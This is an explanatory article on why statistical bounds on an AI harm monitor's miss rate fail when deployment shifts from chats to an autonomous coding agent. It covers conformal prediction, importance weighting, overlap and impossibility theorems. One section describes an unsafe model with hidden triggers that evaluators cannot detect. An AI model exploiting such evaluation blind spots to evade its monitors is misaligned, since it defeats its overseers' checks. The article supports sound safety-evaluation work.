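# Statistical safety guarantees when deployment data no longer overlap with calibration data

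## What a statistical safety guarantee says and assumes

A statistical safety guarantee is an upper bound on how often a system fails, calculated from a sample of cases with known outcomes. A surgical team that has done 300 operations without a certain complication can estimate how common the complication might still be. The developer of an AI system can do the same with a few thousand labelled transcripts. The bound holds for future cases that arise in the same way as the sampled ones. If the developer then gives the system a different job, that condition fails. Statisticians have several methods for extending the guarantee to the new job, such as importance weighting, weighted conformal prediction and off-policy evaluation. All of them reweight the old data, so the old data must contain examples of whatever the new job brings. When the old and new cases have little or nothing in common,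 it is hard to tell what is still known about the system's safety.

### A monitor and its miss rate

Suppose a company runs an AI chat assistant, and a second model, the monitor, reads each transcript and flags replies that look harmful. To test the monitor, the company draws 10,000 chat transcripts at random and pays people to label them. In 40 of them, the labellers find harm that the monitor did not flag. The observed miss rate is 0.4%, and its one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is about 0.52%. Some months later, the company puts the same monitor on an autonomous coding agent, a system that edits files and runs commands with little supervision, and wants to keep quoting the 0.52% bound.

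(The 0.4% is a share of all transcripts. If 200 of the 10,000 contained harm, the monitor missed a fifth of the harmful ones, which sounds much worse and is equally true.)

The input, x, is the transcript, and the outcome, y, is whether harm is present. The calibration distribution, P, produced the labelled chats. The deployment distribution, Q, produces the cases in the monitor's new use, where the company usually has transcripts but no labels. The loss is a number assigned to each case, here 1 if harm passes unflagged and 0 otherwise. The risk is the expected loss under a distribution, which for this loss is the probability of a miss. The company has evidence about the risk under P and wants to know the risk under Q.

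The 0.52% is an upper bound on the risk under P. If the risk were above 0.52%, a sample of 10,000 would contain 40 or fewer misses less than 5% of the time. The 95% applies to the procedure. If a company repeated it with fresh samples each time, the bound would be at or above the true risk at least 95% of the time.

NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a similar distinction for AI benchmarks. Benchmark accuracy is performance on one fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. Similarly, the 0.4% describes 10,000 particular transcripts and the 0.52% describes the population of chats they came from, so neither figure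 describes the coding agent.

### Independent and exchangeable draws

The 0.52% bound assumes that the transcripts are independent draws from P. This assumption can fail even when no coding agent is involved. If the 10,000 transcripts came from 50 heavy users, and each user's chats tended to pass or fail together, the sample would contain much less information than 10,000 independent transcripts, and a correct bound would usually be higher.

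The conformal method below requires only that cases be exchangeable, which is a weaker condition than independence. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. But exchangeable cases can depend on one another. Suppose a coin toss determines at the outset whether every transcript, old and new, will come from a school or from a hospital. Every ordering of the transcripts is still equally likely, but 10,000 hospital transcripts would provide no information about schools, so they could not support a bound on the risk averaged over both. The 0.52% bound therefore requires independence.

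The coding agent breaks both assumptions. Shuffle one of its runs in among the chats and anybody could pick it out.

### When there are no failures at all

The risk of failure may be above zero even if a sample contains no failures. If the risk is r, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives roughly 2.996/n, so with 95% confidence the risk is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits this rule to Hanley and recommends it to surgeons for n above 30. Endoscopic surgery was growing rapidly at the time, and surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications.

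If the monitor had missed nothing in 10,000 transcripts, its bound would have been 0.03%. The company would need three million labelled transcripts without a miss to lower the bound to one in a million. The rule also requires independent draws from P, so a record with no misses on chats has the same limits as a record with 40 misses.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, produces a prediction set for each new case. This is a list of possible outcomes guaranteed to contain the true one with a probability the user chooses, called the coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, which uses a finished model and a separate calibration sample.

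An example with nine transcripts illustrates this. Suppose the monitor outputs a probability for each of two labels, "harmful" and "harmless", and the company wants 80% coverage.

1. For each calibration transcript, compute a score that is high when the model did badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. In order, the nine scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. (In the last case the monitor gave the truth a probability of only 15%.)
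2. Find the threshold. With n scores and a tolerated error rate α, it is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 0.60.
3. For a new transcript, put into the set every label whose score would be 0.60 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.40. If the monitor gives "harmful" 10%, the set contains only "harmless". If it gives "harmful" 45%, both labels go in, and the company might send the transcript to a human reviewer.

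If the new transcript is exchangeable with the nine old ones, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The set contains the true label whenever that score is in the first eight places, which happens with probability 8/10 (or a little more if there are ties). This coverage guarantee holds even for a bad monitor, but the sets will be large and uninformative.

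That coverage is an average over calibration samples. With nine independent calibration cases, the coverage a company actually gets varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using around 1,000 calibration cases, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%.

The guarantee also averages over kinds of case, which matters more for safety. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Prediction sets that are always right for A and always wrong for B still meet a 90% coverage guarantee. A guarantee for each individual input would be better, and it would survive any change in the mix of inputs because it would not depend on the mix. But Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, a method can offer this for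 every possible distribution only if every conceivable outcome appears in the set with probability at least 1 − α, which makes the sets uninformative. The practical guarantee therefore remains an average over P, so it matters how Q differs from P.

### Three ways for the data to change

Inputs and outcomes have a joint distribution, and different parts of it can move.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the outcome for a given input does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. For the monitor, covariate shift might mean that customers start asking more programming questions, while any given transcript is as harmful as it would have been before.

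Under label shift, by contrast, the frequency of each outcome changes, but the inputs that go with each outcome look the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia detector built in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, it suddenly reports pneumonia in 5% of patients. If an outbreak caused this, more patients are sick, but pneumonia looks the same on their X-rays as it did in August. The monitor would face label shift if many more malicious users arrived and behaved like those already in the sample.

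Covariate shift and label shift are easy to confuse, and confusing them can cause serious errors. Lipton and colleagues consider a pneumonia detector whose only input is whether the patient has a cough. A cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia, but it becomes much stronger evidence during an epidemic. Anyone who assumes covariate shift treats the probability of pneumonia given a cough as fixed, and will therefore underestimate how many patients have pneumonia.

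Finally, the relation between input and outcome can change, which is called concept shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines pure concept shift as a change in the labels alone, while the inputs keep their old distribution. The coding agent changes the relation between input and outcome. In a chat window, a command to delete a folder is advice the user can ignore, but when the agent produces the same text, the command runs and deletes the folder.

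Labelled data from P and unlabelled data from Q do not, in general, show which change has occurred. Lipton and colleagues state that correcting for the change is impossible without assumptions about how the joint distribution changes. These assumptions have to come from knowledge of the setting. For the monitor, covariate shift is plausible if the labellers apply the same standard to both jobs and the transcript contains everything relevant to harm. The second condition can fail in the deleted-folder example, because the damage depends on what was in the folder and whether there was a backup, which the transcript may not show.

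Covariate shift alone can push coverage below its target. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) tested ordinary split conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise from NASA, with a target coverage of 90%. Over 5,000 random splits, the intervals contained the true noise level 90.2% of the time on test data from the same source. When the researchers resampled the test data to make some inputs more common, coverage fell to 82.2%. A weighted version of the method, using the exact weights for this shift, raised coverage to 90.8%.

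### The reweighting identity

The weights come from a simple piece of algebra. Write p(x) and q(x) for the probability of input x under P and Q, and r(x) for the average loss on that input. The density ratio, or weight, is w(x) = q(x)/p(x): how many times more likely the input is under Q than under P. Then

risk under Q = Σ q(x) · r(x) = Σ p(x) · w(x) · r(x) = the average under P of weight times loss.

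The proof is just that the p(x) in the denominator of the weight cancels the p(x) in front of the weight. For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums. The proof requires r(x) to be the same under both distributions, which covariate shift ensures for a fixed monitor. It also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input that occurs under Q also occurs under P.

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) cites Kahn and Harris (1951) for importance sampling, which computes an average under one distribution by reweighting draws from a more convenient one. Shimodaira applied this reweighting to covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). One of his applications was sample surveys, where the people sampled differ from the population. He showed that in large samples,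 this density ratio is the best weight for each observation when the statistical model has the wrong form, and equal weights are best when it has the right form. Shimodaira was fitting models, but the company can use the same identity just to estimate a risk.

We can check the identity with an example in which the 10,000 chats fall into two types. The monitor missed harm in 18 of the 9,000 chats where people are just talking, and in 22 of the 1,000 that contain code. The company then starts selling the same chat assistant to programmers, which changes the mix of chats but not the monitor. We treat the observed miss rates as exact.

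| Type of chat | Share under P | Share under Q | Weight | Miss rate | Share under P × weight × miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 90% | 30% | 1/3 | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| Code | 10% | 70% | 7 | 2.2% | 1.54% |
| All chats | 100% | 100% | 1 (average) | 0.4% under P | 1.60% |

Computing the risk under Q directly gives the same answer, since 30% of 0.2% plus 70% of 2.2% is 1.60%. The company can also calculate this figure from its original sample, without labelling more transcripts, by counting each of the 18 conversational misses as a third of a miss and each of the 22 code misses as seven. This gives 160 weighted misses in 10,000 transcripts.

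The risk has quadrupled to about three times the 95% bound, although the monitor performs exactly as before on each type of chat. The bound still holds for the old mix of chats. The company could correct it for the new mix because its sample already included 1,000 chats with code. But a run in which the coding agent edits files and executes commands on its own fits neither row of the table, so the sample contains no losses from such runs to reweight.

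## Overlap, near-separation and full separation

Suppose the company's customers mix old and new uses. Of the transcripts that now reach the monitor, 30% are conversations, 50% are chats with code and 20% are runs of the coding agent. The calibration sample came from a distribution P with 90% conversations, 10% chats with code and no agent runs. The weight is 30/90, or 1/3, for conversations and 50/10, or 5, for chats with code. For agent runs, the weight is undefined because it would require dividing 20% by zero.

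Overlap requires that every set of inputs with probability zero under the calibration distribution P also has probability zero under the deployment distribution Q. In mathematical terms, Q must be "absolutely continuous" with respect to P. The reverse is not required. P may contain inputs that never occur under Q, and these get a weight of zero.

### The part of deployment that calibration covers

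By Lebesgue's decomposition theorem, any Q splits into a part that P covers and a part that it does not. The unsupported mass, q, is the share of Q in the uncovered part, which is 20% in this example. It is a single number, unlike q(x), which is the probability of one input. Under full separation, q is 1. Some set of inputs then has probability one under Q and zero under P, so checking whether an input belongs to that set shows without error which distribution it came from. Under near-separation, q is 0, so overlap holds, but the weights are so uneven that no sample the company could collect would be large enough.

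The true weights carry a trace of the missing part. Their average under P is

Σ p(x) · q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1 − q,

where both sums run only over inputs that P can produce. In the example, 90% of 1/3 plus 10% of 5 is 0.8, and the missing 0.2 is the agent runs.

The weighted miss rate has the same gap. Conversations contribute 0.06% and code 1.10%, so the weighted estimate is 1.16%. The true risk is 1.16% plus a fifth of the miss rate on agent runs, but the sample has no data on agent runs. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that weighting always underestimates the risk when the test data include something the training data lack, provided the loss is always positive. The monitor's loss can be zero, so its weighted estimate is too low unless the monitor never misses in the uncovered part.

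Many analysts rescale their weights to average 1. The company would then report 1.16%/0.8 = 1.45%, which implicitly assumes that the monitor misses as often on agent runs as on everything else.

If all the new transcripts are agent runs, every calibration chat has a true weight of zero. The weighted miss rate is then 0% however dangerous the agent is. This means only that none of the evidence applies, but a reader could mistake it for a perfect score. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives a simple medical example in which the source data include no women, and reweighting the men cannot fill that gap.

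### Overlap in name only

Near-separation is harder to recognise, because nothing is strictly missing. Xu, Wang and Nguyen (2026), in *Stable Causal Estimation with Optimal Transport*, give an example from a US survey of medical spending, in which virtually everyone aged 65 or over has Medicare, the public insurance scheme. A researcher who wants to know how these people would fare without it can compare them only with a small and very unusual group of the same age. Another example compares trainees on a job programme, who are mostly young and poor with short work histories, with respondents to a general survey, who are older, better educated and better paid. Some categories contain almost nobody from one of these groups, although no rule excludes either group from any category.

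Xu and colleagues call overlap nearly violated when the density ratio exceeds some chosen constant. A stronger condition, strict overlap, requires a finite cap on the ratio. A safety guarantee depends on the size of the largest weight, how much of Q has large weights, and how many calibration cases the company can collect.

*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) grades the degrees of overlap between strict overlap and none by how quickly cases become rarer as they get more extreme. When this happens slowly enough ("very weak overlap"), no regular estimator of the average treatment effect, a broad class that includes most standard methods, reaches the usual rate of convergence, at which four times as much data halves the error. More data still reduce the error, but more slowly.

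### Two Gaussians a distance D apart

An example with exact formulas shows how quickly overlap can stop being useful. Describe each transcript by a list of numbers. Under P, the numbers are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under Q, they are the same except that their means have moved, and D is the straight-line distance between the old and new means. (Statisticians call these Gaussians with identity covariance.)

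Only the position along the line joining the two means helps to tell P from Q. Call this position z. It has mean 0 under P and mean D under Q, with standard deviation 1 under both. Dividing one normal density by the other gives a weight of

w = exp(Dz − D²/2).

The log weight is therefore normal with standard deviation D. Its mean is −D²/2 under P and +D²/2 under Q. Several standard measures follow, writing Φ(a) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below a:

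- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P is the average log weight under Q, which is D²/2.
- The best rule for telling P from Q cuts halfway between the means. A share Φ(D/2) of Q lies above the cut, against 1 − Φ(D/2) of P, so TV is 2Φ(D/2) − 1.
- The AUC, a common score for classifiers, is the probability that a random case from Q ranks above a random case from P. A classifier that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The difference between the two positions has mean D and variance 2, so the best possible AUC is Φ(D/√2).
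- The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The mean weight is 1 and the mean squared weight is exp(D²), so in very large samples the ESS is a fraction exp(−D²) of the actual sample size.

The table assumes that each number shifts by 0.3 standard deviations, so D grows with the square root of the count of numbers.

| | D = 1 | D = 3 | D = 6 |
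|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions needed | 11 | 100 | 400 |
| KL divergence | 0.5 | 4.5 | 18 |
| TV | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.997 |
| Best AUC | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.99999 |
| Limiting ESS fraction | 37% | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| exp(KL) | 1.6 | 90 | 66 million |
| Share of Q with weights above 10,000 | about 0% | 6% | 93% |

A shift of 0.3 in one number is hard to detect, since even the best possible rule is right only 56% of the time. TV is then about 0.12, which agrees with the small-shift approximation D/√(2π) from *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017). With 400 numbers, each shifted by 0.3, the best rule is right 99.87% of the time. Modern language models represent text with thousands of numbers, but these are correlated, so small shifts in each may add up to less than they do here.

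The last row shows what this means for calibration data. Inputs with weights above 10,000 are so rare under P that a sample of 10,000 has only about a 2–3% chance of containing one, at both D = 3 and D = 6. They are therefore effectively unsupported for a company with 10,000 transcripts. At D = 6, such inputs make up 93% of deployment.

Yet q is exactly 0 in every column, because a normal density is positive everywhere. At D = 6, the weighted estimate would converge to the right answer with enough transcripts from P, whereas collecting more chats would never produce an agent run.

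The Gaussian example reaches full separation only with infinitely many numbers. Their average is then 0 under P and 0.3 under Q, so it distinguishes the two without error. Long sequences of actions can separate in a similar way. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey across several sciences, distinguishes missing support, thin overlap and the full separation of whole trajectories. It argues that longer time scales make support problems worse because the quantity of interest stops being identifiable, not only because small errors accumulate. An agent that runs for hours produces much longer trajectories than a chat assistant that answers one question.

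### How many calibration cases are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that about exp(KL) draws from P are necessary and sufficient when the log weights under Q cluster around their mean. That mean is the KL divergence, so a typical case from Q has a weight of around exp(KL). Such a case is about exp(KL) times rarer under P than under Q, so a much smaller sample from P will probably contain nothing like it.

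The theorem has two halves. If n = exp(KL + t), the average absolute error is at most

‖f‖ · (e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr(log w > KL + t/2)),

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of the loss under Q and the probability is also under Q. If instead n = exp(KL − t), with t large compared with the spread of the log weights, the method fails even at averaging the weights themselves. Their average should be 1, but it will very probably come out well below 1. For a monitor whose misses are spread across Q, the estimated miss rate will usually be too low as well.

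The more traditional approach is to make the variance of the average weight small. That variance is (mean squared weight − 1)/n, so n has to exceed roughly exp(D²). At D = 3 that is 8,100 cases, compared with 90 from the KL formula. Another of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples uses 100 tosses of a fair coin to study a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Their KL formula gives about 3,700 repetitions, and their variance formula gives about 2.8 million.

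The requirements differ because squaring the weights gives most of the influence to extremely rare cases. In the Gaussian example, Q is centred at a distance D from the mean of P, but the mean squared weight comes mainly from points around 2D, which are rare even in deployment. Most samples contain no such point and may still give a reasonable estimate. The few samples that do contain one give estimates that are far too high, and these errors dominate the variance. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, therefore treats a small mean squared error as sufficient for success but not necessary. These points are so rare that his simulation with 100 million draws underestimated the variance-based requirement at D = 3, giving about 1,000 cases, whereas his formula with the exact mean squared weight gives about 6,700.

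Neither number is a safe target by itself. At n = exp(KL), half of Q in the Gaussian example still has weights above n. When D is 3, the log weights also vary widely, with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 3, so one standard deviation either side of the mean covers sample sizes from about 4 to 1,800. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found the exact condition that Chatterjee and Diaconis had left open. The weighted estimate converges if and only if the weight of a random case from Q, divided by n, tends to zero. (For a rare event, the case comes from Q restricted to that event, with its weight adjusted to match.) At D = 6, a margin of two standard deviations above the mean log weight raises the sample size from 66 million to about 10 trillion.

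TV, by contrast, is a poor guide to sample size once it is close to 1. Between D = 3 and D = 6 it rises only from 0.87 to 0.997, while exp(KL) rises from 90 to 66 million. Sanz-Alonso's TV-based lower bound on sample size never exceeds about seven cases at the error tolerances in his examples.

### Why richer descriptions make overlap harder

In the Gaussian example, we assumed that every extra number brings an extra shift. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, instead assume strict overlap and examine what follows. They consider treated and untreated patients or customers, whose recorded characteristics are the covariates. Strict overlap means that, for some fixed η > 0, a person's probability of treatment lies between η and 1 − η whatever their covariates.

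With two groups of equal size and η = 0.1, the density ratio lies between 1/9 and 9. D'Amour and colleagues' results then imply that no classifier can tell the groups apart with more than 90% accuracy and that the KL divergence is at most 1.76. If the covariates are independent with standard deviation 1, the distance between the groups' means is at most 2.67. None of these limits grows with the number of covariates, so when there are many covariates, the groups' means must be nearly equal on almost all of them. The average difference per covariate is at most 0.27 standard deviations with 100 covariates and 0.027 with 10,000.

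The means can differ more if the covariates are strongly correlated, and strict overlap is much more plausible if the groups differ in only a few respects. Some problems also need less than strict overlap. D'Amour and colleagues point out that two different Gaussians never satisfy it, because their density ratio has no upper limit. This includes the D = 1 case above, where weighting keeps 37% of the sample. Strict overlap matters for methods that are guaranteed to converge at the usual rate across a wide range of possible distributions.

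According to the same paper, adding covariates makes it more plausible that two people with the same covariates are comparable, but also makes the groups easier to separate. Likewise, for the monitor, recording the contents and backups of deleted folders in each transcript would make the covariate shift assumption more plausible, but would also make agent runs look even less like chats.

A common remedy is trimming, which discards cases outside the region of good overlap. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share left after trimming to a given η is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by η. At D = 6 that error rate is 0.135%, so trimming to η = 0.1 leaves at most 1.35% of an equal mixture of P and Q. Any guarantee would then apply only to the remaining cases, which are a small and unusual part of what the agent does.

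### Some hard cases

Suppose the company collects its calibration chats in March and runs the same assistant for the same customers in April. Only the date has changed, but each transcript has a timestamp, so on the full input q is 1 and every true weight is zero. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) constructs a similar example, in which an irrelevant feature takes values between 0 and 1 in the old data and between −1 and 0 in the new. Weighting on both features always gives an estimate of zero, and weighting on the other feature alone corrects it.

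Whether the data separate therefore depends on how the inputs are described. The company can drop the timestamp if, given the rest of the transcript, the miss rate does not depend on the date. The company cannot confirm this assumption about April from March's labels, but it seems reasonable for a timestamp. It would be much less reasonable to delete every trace of file edits and executed commands from the agent's transcripts and then claim that the transcripts overlap with chats.

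The opposite problem is a tiny unsupported region that contains all the harm. Suppose 99.9% of deployment looks exactly like the calibration chats, on which the monitor never misses, and the other 0.1% consists of agent runs that delete files, on which it always misses. Observing no misses on 10,000 calibration chats gives an upper bound of 0.03%, but the true risk is 0.1%. TV is 0.001, and the best classifier for telling the two distributions apart is right 50.05% of the time. The calibration chats all have the same weight, so the ESS is 10,000. These overall measures of similarity look excellent because they give the dangerous region no more importance than its share of deployment.

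Formal overlap does not help much. Suppose P also produces such runs, but only once in ten million transcripts. The KL divergence is then about 0.008, so exp(KL) is barely above 1. This is reasonable for the question the theorem addresses, since ignoring the runs changes the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, but those 0.1 points are the entire risk. A separate theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis covers estimating a small probability with a small relative error. It uses the divergence between P and the part of Q where the event happens. If the runs look the same under both distributions, the required sample is about ten million transcripts.

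Finally, data can look separated even when the distributions are identical. Suppose the company takes 1,000 transcripts from each of two ordinary weeks and describes each transcript with 4,096 numbers. Because there are fewer points than dimensions, a linear rule can separate the two weeks perfectly unless some points happen to line up exactly, as *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) notes. The same rule would do no better than chance on new transcripts. Far fewer dimensions would usually be enough for this to happen. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) recounts Thomas Cover's result that, when labels are random, large datasets almost always become separable once the number of dimensions exceeds half the number of points, which here is about 1,000.

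Testing on fresh data can rule out this kind of illusion, but it cannot easily distinguish near-separation from full separation. At D = 6, the best classifier makes an average of 1.35 errors per 1,000 cases, so it has a 26% chance of a perfect score on 1,000 held-out cases even though q is 0. Fang and colleagues similarly point out that two-sample tests in general detect differences between distributions whether or not any support is missing.

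## Why calibration data cannot bound risk outside their support

In the mixed deployment described earlier, 20% of the monitor's new transcripts are agent runs, and the company has labels only for chats. The 10,000 labelled chats put no limit on the miss rate for those runs if four things are true:

1. Every label comes from the calibration distribution P.
2. A share q of deployment cases lies where P has probability zero.
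3. Nothing restricts the loss on those cases.
4. The system has to act on every case, including those.

Under these conditions, any estimate of the risk under the deployment distribution Q can be wrong by at least q/2, however many chats the company labels.

### Two worlds with the same data

Two possible worlds could have identical transcripts and differ only in whether the agent runs are harmful. For example, a folder that the agent deleted might be worthless in one world and irreplaceable in the other. In the harmless world, no run does any damage, so the loss on every run is 0. In the harmful world, every run does damage and the monitor flags none of them, so the loss on every run is 1.

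The company sees labelled chats and unlabelled deployment transcripts, and these have the same distribution in both worlds. Any procedure it uses will therefore give the same estimate R in both. Write c for the part of the risk that comes from covered cases, which was 1.16% in the example. The true risk is c in the harmless world and c + q in the harmful one. Wherever R lies, its distances from these two numbers add up to at least the gap between them:

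|R − c| + |R − (c + q)| ≥ q.

The two errors cannot both be below q/2. If R varies from sample to sample, averaging gives the same bound for the expected errors.

The company's best estimate is the midpoint of the possible range. With q = 20%, the true risk could be anything from 1.16% to 21.16%, so an estimate of 11.16% is wrong by 10 percentage points if the true risk is at either end. If every new transcript is an agent run, q is 1 and c is 0, so the best estimate is 50%, which the company could have given without labelling any transcripts.

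Upper bounds have the same problem. To be valid with 95% confidence, a bound must be at least c + q in at least 95% of calibration samples from the harmful world. Calibration samples have the same distribution in the harmless world, so the bound is that high equally often there. When q = 1, that means a bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing.

Collecting more labelled chats does not help, because the proof holds for any number of them. Assuming covariate shift does not help either, because it constrains the labels only for inputs that occur under both P and Q.

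Unlabelled agent runs help a little in this example, because the loss counts only unflagged harm and the company can run the monitor on the new transcripts without labelling them. If the monitor flags 5% of agent runs, the loss on those runs is 0 whatever they contain, so the worst possible miss rate on agent runs falls from 100% to 95%. The most worrying monitors flag almost nothing, and for them the worst case stays close to 100%.

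### When risky cases are merely rare in testing

The proof uses a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability causes nearly the same problem. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow but whose owner drives in snow on nearly every trip.

The formal version compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves differently only on certain "trigger" inputs. These have probability at most ε in evaluation and at least δ in deployment, and L is the difference in expected loss between trigger inputs and all others. The chance that m independent tests all avoid the trigger is at least (1 − ε)^m. When they do, the tester sees the same behaviour from either model, although the two deployment risks differ by at least δL. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the models, the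 tester's expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose one in 100,000 calibration transcripts is dangerous, compared with half of deployment transcripts, and that only dangerous transcripts lead to a loss, which they always do. Then ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.5 and L = 1. With m = 10,000, the chance of seeing no dangerous transcript is about 90%, and the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. In the worse case, the company's estimate of the risk is off by about 11 percentage points on average. Overlap formally holds here, but the dangerous transcripts have a weight of 50,000. The company would need about 300,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous one.

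The constant in this bound is conservative because Srivastava's proof counts an error only when the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks. Adding the errors in both worlds, as in the proof above, doubles the bound to about 0.23.

The result requires the unsafe model to behave exactly like the safe one on every input that is not a trigger, the tests to be independent draws from the evaluation distribution, and the tester to have no access to deployment data or the model's internals. Srivastava also assumes that a single trigger input is enough to identify the unsafe model, which favours the tester. The bound describes the worst case, and Srivastava does not argue that ordinary trained models contain such triggers.

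The figure of 0.11 applies to a company that draws chats at random, and would not apply to one that deliberately wrote test cases resembling agent runs. For testers who choose their own inputs, Srivastava proves a bound of only (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is about two in a million with the same numbers. The bound is this small because the proof hides the triggers by scattering them at random among all possible inputs, so they make up only about ε of deployment inputs too. To make triggers common in deployment but still impossible for the tester to find, Srivastava assumes a cryptographic function that is infeasible to invert without a secret key, and gives the key to the deployment environment but not to the tester.

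### Learning without bounded weights

A company that wants a better answer has to reject one of the four premises. It can reject the premise that every label comes from P by labelling some deployment cases. It can reject the premise that the system must act on every case by letting the system abstain, for example by passing unfamiliar cases to a person. It can change the size of q to some extent by describing its inputs differently, as the timestamp example showed. The remaining premise is that nothing restricts the loss on uncovered cases, and much of learning theory replaces it with a more optimistic assumption.

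Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, assume covariate shift and add smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar probabilities of each label. P then needs to produce cases close to the deployment cases but not identical to them. They measure closeness by a "transfer exponent", γ. Scale distances so that no two inputs are more than 1 apart. Then γ is the smallest number for which some constant C > 0 satisfies

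P(ball) ≥ C · Q(ball) · r^γ

for every ball of radius r around a typical deployment input. If the weights are bounded, γ is 0. A larger γ means that calibration cases thin out faster as the ball shrinks, so each calibration label is worth less.

Suppose P is spread evenly over a cube and Q over a flat slice through it. The slice has no volume, so a point drawn from P has probability zero of lying on it, and the two distributions are fully separated. But γ is only 1, and a learner can succeed using labels from P alone, because many calibration points lie just off the slice and smoothness rules out sharp differences between labels on the slice and those right beside it.

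Transfer in the other direction fails. Most of the cube is nowhere near the slice, so γ is infinite when the labels come from the slice and deployment covers the cube. It is also infinite when P leaves out a whole region of deployment, or when P and Q are Gaussians far enough apart. Kpotufe and Martinet find that in these cases labels from P barely affect how fast a learner can improve, even with exact knowledge of the input distribution. Autonomous runs seem more like a missing region than a thin slice through the space of chats, although this depends on how the company measures similarity.

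*On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) restricts the classifiers instead of assuming that P and Q are close. In one of its examples, P is uniform on the surface of a sphere and Q is uniform on the surface of a larger sphere with the same centre, so the two surfaces share no points. The only permitted classifiers are flat cuts through the centre, which label a point by its direction and ignore its distance. If the labels have no noise and the same cut is correct on both spheres, a classifier with 1% error on the small sphere also has 1% error on the large one.

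This works because the best permitted classifier is the same under P and Q. Hanneke and Kpotufe say that they can drop this assumption, but that the extra error P's best classifier makes under Q is then unavoidable. Measuring that extra error would require labels from Q.

Both papers also bound excess error, which is how much worse a learned classifier is than the best available one. The company instead needs a limit on the miss rate of a monitor it has already built. A classifier can have zero excess error and still be dangerous if the best available one misses a third of harmful agent runs.

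### Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

Domain adaptation means learning from labelled data in one setting to make predictions in another. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines three common assumptions: that the inputs have similar distributions in the two settings, that some permitted classifier does well in both, and that covariate shift holds. It proves that covariate shift together with only one of the other two is not enough to guarantee successful adaptation. As *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states the result, for any learner and any amount of labelled P data and unlabelled Q data, there are cases in which, with probability at least one half, the learner's error under Q is at least one half, which is no better than a coin toss.

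In the survey's example, evenly spaced points on a line belong alternately to P and Q, with every P point labelled 0 and every Q point labelled 1. The permitted classifiers are thresholds, which give one label to all points below a cutoff and the other label to all points above it. Thresholds can barely distinguish the two sets of inputs, and the covariate shift assumption holds because no point belongs to both sets. But the best classifier for P is wrong on nearly all of Q. A smoothness assumption would rule out this example, because the labels flip between neighbouring points.

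Reweighting does not reliably help. Ben David and colleagues describe pairs of tasks that look the same in the training inputs, yet reweighting greatly improves learning in one and badly harms it in the other.

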